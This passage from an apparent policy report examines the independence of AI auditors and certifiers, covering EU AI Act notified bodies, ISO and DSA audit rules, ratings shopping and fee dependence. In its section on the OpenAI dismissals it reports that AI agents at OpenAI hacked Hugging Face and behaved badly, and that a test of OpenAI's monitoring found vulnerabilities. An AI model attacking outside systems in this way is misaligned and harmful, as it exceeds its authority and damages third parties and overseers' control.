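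The body has much better access rights than most AI evaluators, who get only what developers choose to give them. Under Annex VII, it can get full access to training, validation and testing data where its task requires this, demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can access the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

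Each member state has a notifying authority that designates certifiers and monitors them. Under *Article 30*, if the Commission or another member state objects to a designation, the Commission decides whether the designation is justified. If a certifier stops meeting the requirements, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The certifier then has 10 days to tell its clients.

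Some of the body's certificates can remain valid after it loses its designation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, the authority makes the body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. After a withdrawal of designation, the others stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This lets providers that did nothing wrong keep their access to the market, but it also means a buyer can't assume that the issuer of a valid certificate is still in good standing.

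A government may be reluctant to remove a certifier that employs its citizens. Article 37 lets the Commission investigate any notified body whose competence or independence is in doubt. If the Commission finds that the body fails the requirements and the member state does nothing, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself. None of the American laws in the previous section gives a second authority a comparable power.

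Member states have designated very few bodies, and possibly none, under the AI Act so far. The official count is in the Commission's NANDO database, which lists notified bodies by the law they work under. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* names DEKRA, a German testing company, as the first body to gain accreditation for biometric systems under the Act. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a body can issue certificates only after a member state designates it. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late to appoint the authorities that designate bodies.

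Certifiers that already assess medical devices and other products will probably do much of the early work. The amending regulation lets them assess the AI in those products if an authority has checked them against Article 31's main rules on independence, consultancy and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products take effect.

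### ISO certificates and accreditation

A company anywhere in the world can seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its procedures for managing AI. The certificate does not replace an assessment under the AI Act, and certifiers must meet different requirements for each. Jacobs and colleagues report that for assessments under Annex VII, European accreditors prefer ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for bodies that certify products, because these assessments include examining a system's technical documentation.

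Bodies that certify management systems of any kind follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certifier's income comes from the clients it judges, which the standard describes as a threat to impartiality. The certifier must identify such threats and show how it removes or reduces them. It may not offer management-system consultancy at all. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait two years before certifying that client's system, and an individual who advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing that client. The people who carried out an audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

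ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids a certifier from suggesting that certification will be easier or cheaper if the client hires a particular consultancy. This matters for AI because young companies often buy advice, compliance software and an introduction to an auditor as a package. But the standard lets the client choose its certifier and sets no limit on how many years the two can work together.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Its main contribution is its competence requirements. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a standards seller's page, states that accreditors can base their decisions on the standard. An accreditor could then reject a certifier whose auditors understand information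 security but not AI.

Any firm can issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because ISO develops standards and does not certify companies or license those who do. Accreditation provides a check on certifiers, which includes watching their auditors at work. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, so a European certifier has little opportunity to seek a lenient accreditor, whereas the United States has several private accreditation bodies.

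No outsider has confirmed that an unaccredited certifier observes the two-year gaps or that its auditors know the subject, though it may still do careful work. If it sells certificates to anyone who pays, no accreditor can suspend it, and buyers may have nobody to complain to except the certifier itself.

Checking a certificate's accreditation takes a few minutes. An accredited certificate normally names the certification body and its accreditation body. The accreditation body's website lists the certifiers it has approved and the standards each one covers, which must include ISO/IEC 42001 for the certifier in question. A certifier accredited only for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, is not accredited to certify AI management systems. Anyone can set up a company that calls itself an accreditation body, so the check also includes confirming that the accreditor belongs to the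 international arrangement under which accreditors assess one another.

The certifier should confirm on request that the certificate is still valid. The IAF CertSearch database also lists many accredited certificates, but not all of them, so a missing entry is a reason to ask the certifier rather than proof that the certificate is invalid. The reader should also compare the certificate's stated scope with the product being sold, because a company can have a single office or product line certified and put the logo on its home page.

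### Auditors under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets more precise limits on auditors than either of these schemes. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to the amending regulation, these audits and the platforms' own risk assessments are now the starting point for assessing AI systems built into such platforms.

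Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, an auditor must not have provided the platform or companies connected with it with non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit to providing none for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than 10 consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

| Subject | AI Act notified body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 certifier | Digital Services Act auditor |
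|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | Member state | Accreditation body, if the certifier applies | Nobody |
| Other services | No consultancy that might conflict with its judgement | No management-system consultancy; two-year gap after internal audits | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after |
| Longest engagement | No limit | No limit | 10 consecutive years |
| Fee that depends on the result | No express ban | A threat that the certifier must manage | Forbidden |
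| Who normally chooses and pays | Provider | Client | Platform |

The 12-month ban after the audit, which California's AB 1405 lacks, stops an auditor from softening its report in the hope of winning a related consulting contract soon afterward. But the ban applies to services, not jobs, so an individual auditor can still hope to be hired by the platform. It also covers only services related to the audit. A firm could audit how a platform moderates content while another department advises it on tax, and the tax work might be worth far more than the audit.

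The ten-year limit does little to reduce the pressure on auditors to please their clients in the early years. The first audits took place in 2024, so the limit will not require any platform to change auditors before 2034. An auditor replaced after a harsh first report could lose nine years of fees. The limit does eventually bring in a new auditor, who may notice what a predecessor overlooked.

The Digital Services Act also has no licensing system for auditors. The platform checks whether a firm meets the conditions and then hires it. The AI Act provides for close supervision of certifiers but sets few numerical limits. A new scheme could combine the AI Act's supervision with the Digital Services Act's numerical limits.

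### The PIP breast implants

Most of these rules concern ties between the auditor and the client. A scandal over French breast implants shows that an established notified body can fail even when nobody has proved a forbidden tie.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Its notified body from 1997 was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system and design documents and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. Every visit was arranged in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. In those years, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after an unusual number of implants ruptured. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

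Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the wrong silicone was being used. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left patients' claims for damages to national law.

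National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because it found no such evidence in her case. In 2020, however, it held that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

EU medical device law now requires much of what TÜV Rheinland did not do. Under a regulation adopted in 2017, notified bodies must audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of products during those audits. The same person generally may not lead audits of one manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

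The AI Act has not adopted these safeguards for the systems it regulates directly. Annex VII requires "periodic audits" but does not set their frequency or require any to be unannounced. The notified body "may" run additional tests during those audits. A provider of an emotion-recognition system could show its notified body the documented version but sell customers a cheaper one trained on worse data. If the body came only by appointment and tested only what it was shown, it could certify the system for years. A body that wants to keep its client can also easily skip optional tests. AI-enabled medical devices are better protected because the device rules also apply to them.

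### Choosing among bodies in many countries

A certificate from a notified body in any member state gives a provider access to the whole EU market, and the provider can normally choose any body designated for its kind of system. A German company that expects difficult questions from a German notified body can apply in a country whose authority supervises notified bodies less strictly. Buyers in Germany then depend on an authority they have no influence over, unless the Commission intervenes.

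The AI Act restricts this choice by requiring the provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This stops the provider from applying to several bodies at once and using whichever passes the system. Under Article 45, a body that refuses a certificate must inform the other bodies, so they should know about a formal refusal if the provider later applies to them.

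But a notified body usually reveals its doubts long before it decides, through its questions and requests for tests. A provider that expects a refusal can withdraw and apply elsewhere with revised documents, which are arguably no longer "the same application". The AI Act does not require anyone to report the withdrawal, whereas medical device law requires the notified body to tell the other notified bodies and the manufacturer to mention it in its next application. The AI Act could adopt both duties with little added burden. ISO certification has no general duty to report withdrawals either, so a company that dislikes one certifier's questions can go to another without disclosing it.

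Notified bodies also compete on speed. A vendor's press release, *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), cites a Commission survey in which 71% of medical device bodies said a product certificate takes more than 13 months. The release puts the backlog at over 15,000 applications for 51 active bodies, or about 300 each. From 2028, each body will have to publish its median time from application to certificate. Manufacturers can then see which bodies are fastest, but a body could be fast because it is efficient or because it is willing to ask fewer questions. Publishing refusal and withdrawal rates alongside the times would help authorities tell the difference.

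The 2026 amendments remove the provider's choice of notified body in some cases. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or a high-risk system is part of a very large platform, the Commission's AI Office takes charge of any third-party assessment the Act requires. This will probably affect mainly biometric systems. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but the body has to satisfy the Commission to get more of this work.

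## Testing whether an auditor depends on its client

An auditor can follow every conflict-of-interest rule in the American, European and ISO schemes and still stand to lose a great deal by refusing to pass a client. The rules mostly ban particular ties, such as shares or consultancy. Dependence more broadly means how much the client can take away from the auditor, and how easily, whether that is money, access, a future job or the right to publish. Outsiders can look for signs of most of these ties.

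### Fees and other business

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" The share of an auditor's income that comes from a client and its affiliates is a better measure of this dependence than the size of the contract, because a $2 million contract that is minor for a global accounting firm could pay most of a small evaluator's staff. International ethics rules for accountants treat a share above 15% for two years running as a threat to independence when the client is a listed company. Readers can calculate the same share for an AI auditor if it publishes its income by client.

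A client can pay its auditor more for other work than for the audit. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its books and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

A similar arrangement now exists in AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for this work. NPR reported that Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote its tools to large companies, and that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Nothing suggests that Faculty's evaluators have softened a finding. But Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation contract if its relationship with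 Anthropic worsened, so a reader needs to know what Anthropic pays Accenture as a whole, including Faculty.

### Jobs, friends and donors

Evaluators' staff can often earn more by joining a company they assess. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, named rapidly rising pay at AI companies as one reason METR struggles to recruit. Anyone testing an auditor's independence can check where its staff came from and where they went afterwards, especially those who led favourable audits. One move between an auditor and its client proves little in a field this small, but several in a row would be worrying. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions.

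Personal ties are harder to see unless the auditor discloses them. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

Investors and donors can also connect an auditor to its client. If one fund owns shares in both a developer and its evaluator, a harsh report costs the evaluator's own shareholder money. Nonprofits have a milder version of this problem. The foundation Coefficient Giving supports the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving also gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects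 AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. An evaluator that hopes for some of that money has a reason to want both companies to do well, even if no donor ever mentions a report.

A published list of donors is a good sign, but it also matters when the auditor disclosed them. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) covered complaints that Epoch AI had been slow to reveal that OpenAI supported its mathematics test, FrontierMath. OpenAI had meanwhile announced its o3 model's score on the test. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation. The funding may have had no effect, but people who read the score before the disclosure could not take the funding into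 account.

### Access and control over publication

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" in negotiations over access to unreleased models. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The contract will normally show whether the developer can end access at will. It is a warning sign if a developer gives an evaluator early access to one model, receives a critical report, and doesn't invite the evaluator back for the next.

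A client that controls publication can suppress findings without influencing the auditor's judgement. METR's publication terms have improved a good deal since its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it asked people not to call the work an audit.

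METR no longer needed the companies' approval to publish the industry-wide report from its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

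### Governments and the auditing industry

An auditor can also serve a government's interests at the expense of its readers. *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts a March 2025 Wired report that NIST, the US standards agency, had told scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute to stop using phrases such as "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, takes no fees from developers but still needs their models. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving it early access, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

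Political pressure could make an auditor too lenient or too harsh, since officials may want a national champion to pass or a company they dislike to fail. Readers can check whether a government can edit the auditor's reports or dismiss its head, and whether the auditor's choice of subjects changed abruptly after an election.

Auditors gain from laws that require audits, and established auditors gain from entry conditions that newcomers can't meet. Fathom, which the California committee describes as a would-be certifier, told CNBC that it helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and several of them work for organisations that evaluate or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Few other people know enough to write such proposals, and the proposals may well be good.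 But lawmakers should scrutinise any rule that measures an auditor by its size, paperwork or years in business, because such rules favour established auditors. It is another sign of this kind of capture if auditors never publicly criticise each other's audits.

### When honest reporting pays

The fees an auditor would expect to lose by reporting that a system should fail show how strong these pressures are. If the yearly fee is *f*, both sides expect to work together for *n* more years, and reporting the failure raises the chance of losing the client by *q*, then the expected loss is *q* × *n* × *f*.

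Passing the system carries a different risk. Let *p* be the chance that somebody later shows the report was wrong and the auditor should have known, and let *F* be everything the auditor then loses, including fines, damages and other clients. Honest reporting pays when

*p* × *F* > *q* × *n* × *f*

If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client, expects to keep the client for five more years, and has a 60% chance of losing it by reporting honestly, an honest report would lose the auditor an expected $6 million in fees. If a dishonest report has a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $120 million to deter it. The maximum penalty in Illinois is $3 million, and it applies only to developers.

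Other business with the same client raises the figure quickly. The last column of the table shows the figure if the auditor also earns $10 million a year from consulting and would lose that work along with the audit.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, audit fee only | Penalty needed, with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 million | $720 million |
| 10% | $60 million | $360 million |
| 25% | $24 million | $144 million |
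| 50% | $12 million | $72 million |

These figures treat the whole fee as profit. An auditor that keeps a quarter of its fees after costs has $1.5 million at stake in the basic case, and a penalty above $30 million would be enough to deter it. That is still a lot for a small firm. Because a firm can't pay more than it owns, raising the fine above that amount has no further effect, and only a better chance of detection helps.

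An auditor can lose more from being shut out of the market than from a fine. If it has *N* equal clients and all of them leave when someone exposes a false report, it loses *N* × *n* × *f*. The fee and the number of years then cancel out, and honesty is more profitable when *N* is greater than *q* ÷ *p*. With the same figures, the auditor needs more than 12 clients. A firm that certifies hiring software could easily have that many, but a specialist in the most capable models could not, since only six companies signed the voluntary safety document that President Trump presented in September 2026. Even if all six were its clients, the chance of detection would have to be above 10% for honesty to be more profitable.

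An auditor that fails this test may still be honest. Many evaluators chose the work because they worry about AI, and some would report a failure whatever the consequences for themselves. But the reader then has to rely on their character, which is hard to judge from outside. The 5% may also be too high for an omission, because a reader who never sees the evidence is unlikely to notice that something is missing.

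### Evaluators that take no fee

An auditor that refuses payment can still depend on a developer for access to its models. Suppose a nonprofit raises $10 million a year, including $2 million from donors attracted by its work on one developer's unreleased models. If a critical report would probably end its access to those models, the nonprofit has $2 million a year at risk, as much as the auditor with the $2 million fee. It may also care more about the research it could no longer do than about the money.

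METR is close to this position, because no developer could bankrupt it by ending a contract. METR says it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office.

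METR has also tightened its rules on gifts. Barnes once said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as senior decision-makers were excluded and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by AI company employees or at their direction. The rule doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, who may also hold shares in these companies.

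METR uses a large amount of free computing on the companies' models. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, it has acknowledged that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations cordial. METR wrote in its report on the 2026 pilot that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

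Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons hurts readers more, because an insurer or a buyer choosing between two developers wants to know which is safer. METR's admission is also better evidence than Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's remark to Jefferson Public Radio about evaluators who hold back to keep their access. Her account is second-hand and the evaluators are anonymous, whereas METR made a statement under its own name that could damage its credibility. An evaluator that discloses nothing may well depend on its clients more than METR does.

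### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist to examine the agents' behaviour, and METR said it took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises and covers 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July and reports that OpenAI set this limit. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

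The resulting report was unflattering to OpenAI, showing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. Free access on the client's terms therefore did not prevent criticism, but it may have prevented a fuller report.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". In the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he says he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

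Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access.

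OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it attributed the dismissals to violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and gave no details. It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of sensitive information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

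This implies that dealings with an outside evaluator were part of OpenAI's case against the researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the same. It is still disputed whether those dealings broke the rules and whether they were the real reason for the firings, and the public evidence doesn't settle either point. OpenAI hasn't shown what the researchers did, but a company with a sound case might keep quiet for legal reasons.

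The dismissals matter to auditors even if OpenAI was justified in making them. An evaluator needs employees who will explain a confusing log or mention a document the evaluator wasn't shown. Balesni said some former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The three researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help OpenAI show exactly which rule an employee had broken.

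Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, which may reflect its duty of confidentiality or a wish to protect its access. According to its *Updates*, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October. The test had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had therefore not stopped METR from publishing critical findings, though the test may have begun before the dismissals.

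### The researchers' letter and the developers' case

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluation. Jefferson Public Radio reported that they included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The signatories urged developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff.

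Admitting several groups would change the calculation above. Suppose a second, honest group has a 50% chance of finding and reporting the failure that the first auditor left out. The chance of detection rises from 5% to about 53%, and the necessary penalty falls from $120 million to about $11 million. But a developer with several evaluators can more easily do without any one of them, so the proposal works best if the developer can't drop a group for being critical.

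Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A full account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help criminals, and a rival could profit from details of how a company trains its models. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as technical material. Brundage and colleagues favour deep access for auditors but agree that many details should stay confidential. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on the developer's premises.

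This is a reason to withhold technical details, but not to let the developer decide whether a conclusion appears. An opinion column in Financial Express proposes a workable division: the developer may correct errors, add evidence and point out security risks, while an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to leave out. The public version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement, so it could omit the steps of an attack but not the finding that the attack works.

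Developers also have a case for choosing their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading developers, points out that outsiders can test a safety claim by methods the developer didn't use. Such testing takes specialists, and a developer knows better than most officials who they are. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Excluding all of them would leave independent auditors who miss serious faults.

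Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in established industries. Donations are not a complete solution. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow.

These arguments justify a demanding test of competence and some tolerance for old ties. They give much less support to letting the client choose and drop its auditor, because someone else could choose from the same group of experts. The Frontier Model Forum also lists adding to a developer's capacity for internal assessments as a use of outside assessors. This work is useful but has little to do with independence, and a firm that has done it should not later certify the result.

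### Questions to put to an auditor

A buyer, insurer or regulator can ask an auditor these questions before relying on its report. A refusal to answer is also informative, unless the auditor can point to a specific duty of confidentiality.

- What share of its income has come from the client and its affiliates in each of the past three years, counting every service? A figure for the audit alone is not enough.
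- Who funds or owns the auditor, and do those people hold shares in AI companies?
- Which members of the audit team have worked for the client, have close ties to its staff or are discussing a job there? Where did the people who led its earlier audits go next?
- Who can end the auditor's access, and on what grounds? Has a developer ever reduced access after a critical report?
- What did the auditor ask for and not get? For a serious incident, METR thinks investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
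- Could the client's employees speak to the auditor without a manager present, and did a written rule protect them?
- Could the client have stopped publication or withdrawn without anyone knowing? Who decided on the redactions, and what changed after the client saw the draft?
- When did the auditor last give a paying client an unfavourable result, and did that client hire it again?
- If the report turns out to be wrong, who is likely to discover it, and what would the auditor lose? The answer can go straight into the calculation above, with the auditor's income from the client on the other side.

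## Stopping developers from shopping for a lenient auditor

An auditor can answer all these questions well and still be the fifth one the developer tried. Even honest auditors make mistakes, so a developer with an unsound system can keep commissioning audits until an auditor passes it by mistake.

### Repeated audits by honest auditors

In the earlier example, an honest auditor mistakenly passes 20% of unsound systems. If five such auditors examine the same unsound system and their mistakes are independent, there is a 33% chance that all five fail it. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

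1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

In that example, 800 of the 1,000 systems are sound. If each system goes to five auditors, practically all of the sound ones get at least one pass, but so do about 134 of the 200 unsound ones. If developers publish only the passes, a reader's confidence that a passed system is sound falls from 95% to about 86%. With ten auditors it falls to 82%, hardly better than the 80% the reader could have assumed without any audit.

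An unsound system needs five audits on average to get its first pass. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a frontier audit was $300,000, so five would cost $1.5 million. A start-up might not be able to afford this, but a developer with billions in revenue easily could.

Developers gain less from shopping for an auditor if all auditors use the same tests, because the auditors then miss the same faults. When auditors use different tests, developers who can hide results benefit, but readers who see every result benefit even more. A reader who saw one pass and four failures would be less than 0.1% confident that the system was sound.

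### Two models of ratings shopping

Economists studied this problem among credit rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. These agencies grade bonds and similar investments by their risk of default. The issuer, usually a company or bank selling the investment, pays for the rating.

Skreta and Veldkamp wanted to explain why credit ratings became inflated only shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. In their 2009 model, every agency gives an honest and unbiased estimate of an investment's value. The issuer sees several ratings and publishes the best, and investors don't account for the ones it withheld. Agencies largely agree about simple investments, so issuers gain little from shopping. They disagree more about complex ones, so the best rating is well above the average.

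If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the higher of two ratings exceeds the true value by about 0.56*σ* on average, and the highest of five by about 1.16*σ*. Adding agencies therefore makes the published ratings more biased, even if no agency lowers its standards. AI auditors probably disagree at least as much as rating agencies did, since their methods are newer.

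*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that can also lie. An agency sets its fee, examines an investment that has a 50% chance of being good, and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives. If an investment defaults and the agency had inflated its rating, investors ignore that agency from then on. An agency therefore inflates a rating when its fee exceeds the value of the future business it expects to lose, much as in the honest-reporting condition above.

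One honest agency can produce a better outcome than two, even though two reports contain more information than one. Suppose two honest agencies disagree about an investment. The issuer buys only the favourable report, and trusting investors buy too much. With a single honest agency, an issuer that dislikes the rating can only go without one, and trusting investors keep their original 50% estimate. The result holds only if enough investors are trusting, because nobody gains from shopping when every investor accounts for it.

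In the same model, two honest agencies do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. Requiring issuers to buy both ratings also does better than leaving the two agencies unregulated, because issuers can no longer leave out the less favourable rating. The model therefore does not show that a government should license only one AI auditor.

### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

Issuers usually paid a credit rating agency only if they published its rating. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that ratings shopping was common. Bolton and colleagues quote him as saying that the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

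Griffin and Tang studied collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks cut into slices of different risk. They found that 98.6% of the slices with the top rating did not meet the credit rating agencies' own reported standard for it. The agencies had adjusted the results of their risk models, nearly always upwards, and the deals with larger adjustments later had more downgrades.

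Those findings show that agencies inflated ratings, which is different from issuers shopping for them. The best evidence of shopping comes from deals that only one agency rated. Two studies found that these deals were later downgraded more often and more sharply, as one would expect if other agencies had seen them and been less generous. But in one of the studies only 1% of deals had a single rating, and Griffin and Tang found no sign that deals with several ratings defaulted less often.

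Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost all ordinary corporate bonds, so issuers have little opportunity to shop for ratings. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings of these bonds still rose, and became less accurate, as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Agencies that compete for clients can lower their standards even when no client hides a report, so a ban on shopping would not have been enough to fix credit ratings.

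### Would AI verifiers repeat this history?

Scholl compares IVOs to the rating agencies, which the government had approved just as it would license IVOs. He argues that the agencies were lenient because strictness would have lost them business immediately, while the penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened their survival. He gives a more recent example from accounting, where the auditors of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000.

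He also doubts that customers would demand strict verification. People buying a building want the fire code enforced because a fire could destroy their own property, but a company buying an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier because much of the harm from a failure would fall on others.

Supporters of IVOs reply that a public standard limits how lenient a verifier can be. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes this case, though it doesn't mention Scholl. The government would define what counts as safe enough, and licensed verifiers would have to test the models themselves with their own methods. Fathom wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks, but it concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification, which is close to Scholl's argument.

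A public standard would stop a developer from looking for the verifier with the weakest definition of safety. The rating agencies, by contrast, each defined their own top grade. But two honest verifiers can still disagree about the same model under the same standard, especially one as open to interpretation as the FRONTIER Act's, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. The agencies' record also shows that a written standard does little unless someone checks that graders apply it.

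The comparison with credit ratings fits hiring software and ISO certification better than it fits frontier models. Sellers of hiring software and applicants for an ISO certificate can choose among many competing firms, and can quietly try another if one looks difficult. The developer of a frontier model often has only days or weeks before release, and each extra auditor is another outsider who sees its secrets. Such a developer is more likely to pick one auditor with a reputation for leniency than to commission several reports and publish only the most favorable. The FRONTIER Act would also make a finished report hard to hide, because the government would get its own copy.

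Leniency is harder to detect in AI verification than in credit rating. Thousands of bonds come due every year, so investors eventually learn which agencies were too generous. AI catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might work for many years before anything exposed it.

The organisations that train and credential auditors can also contribute to leniency. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that these organisations may compete by making their credentials quicker and cheaper to get. The paper recommends a legal minimum for auditors' training.

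### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under *Local Law 144 of 2021*. Employers must have an independent auditor examine a covered tool within the year before they use it, and must publish a summary of the most recent audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most often selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

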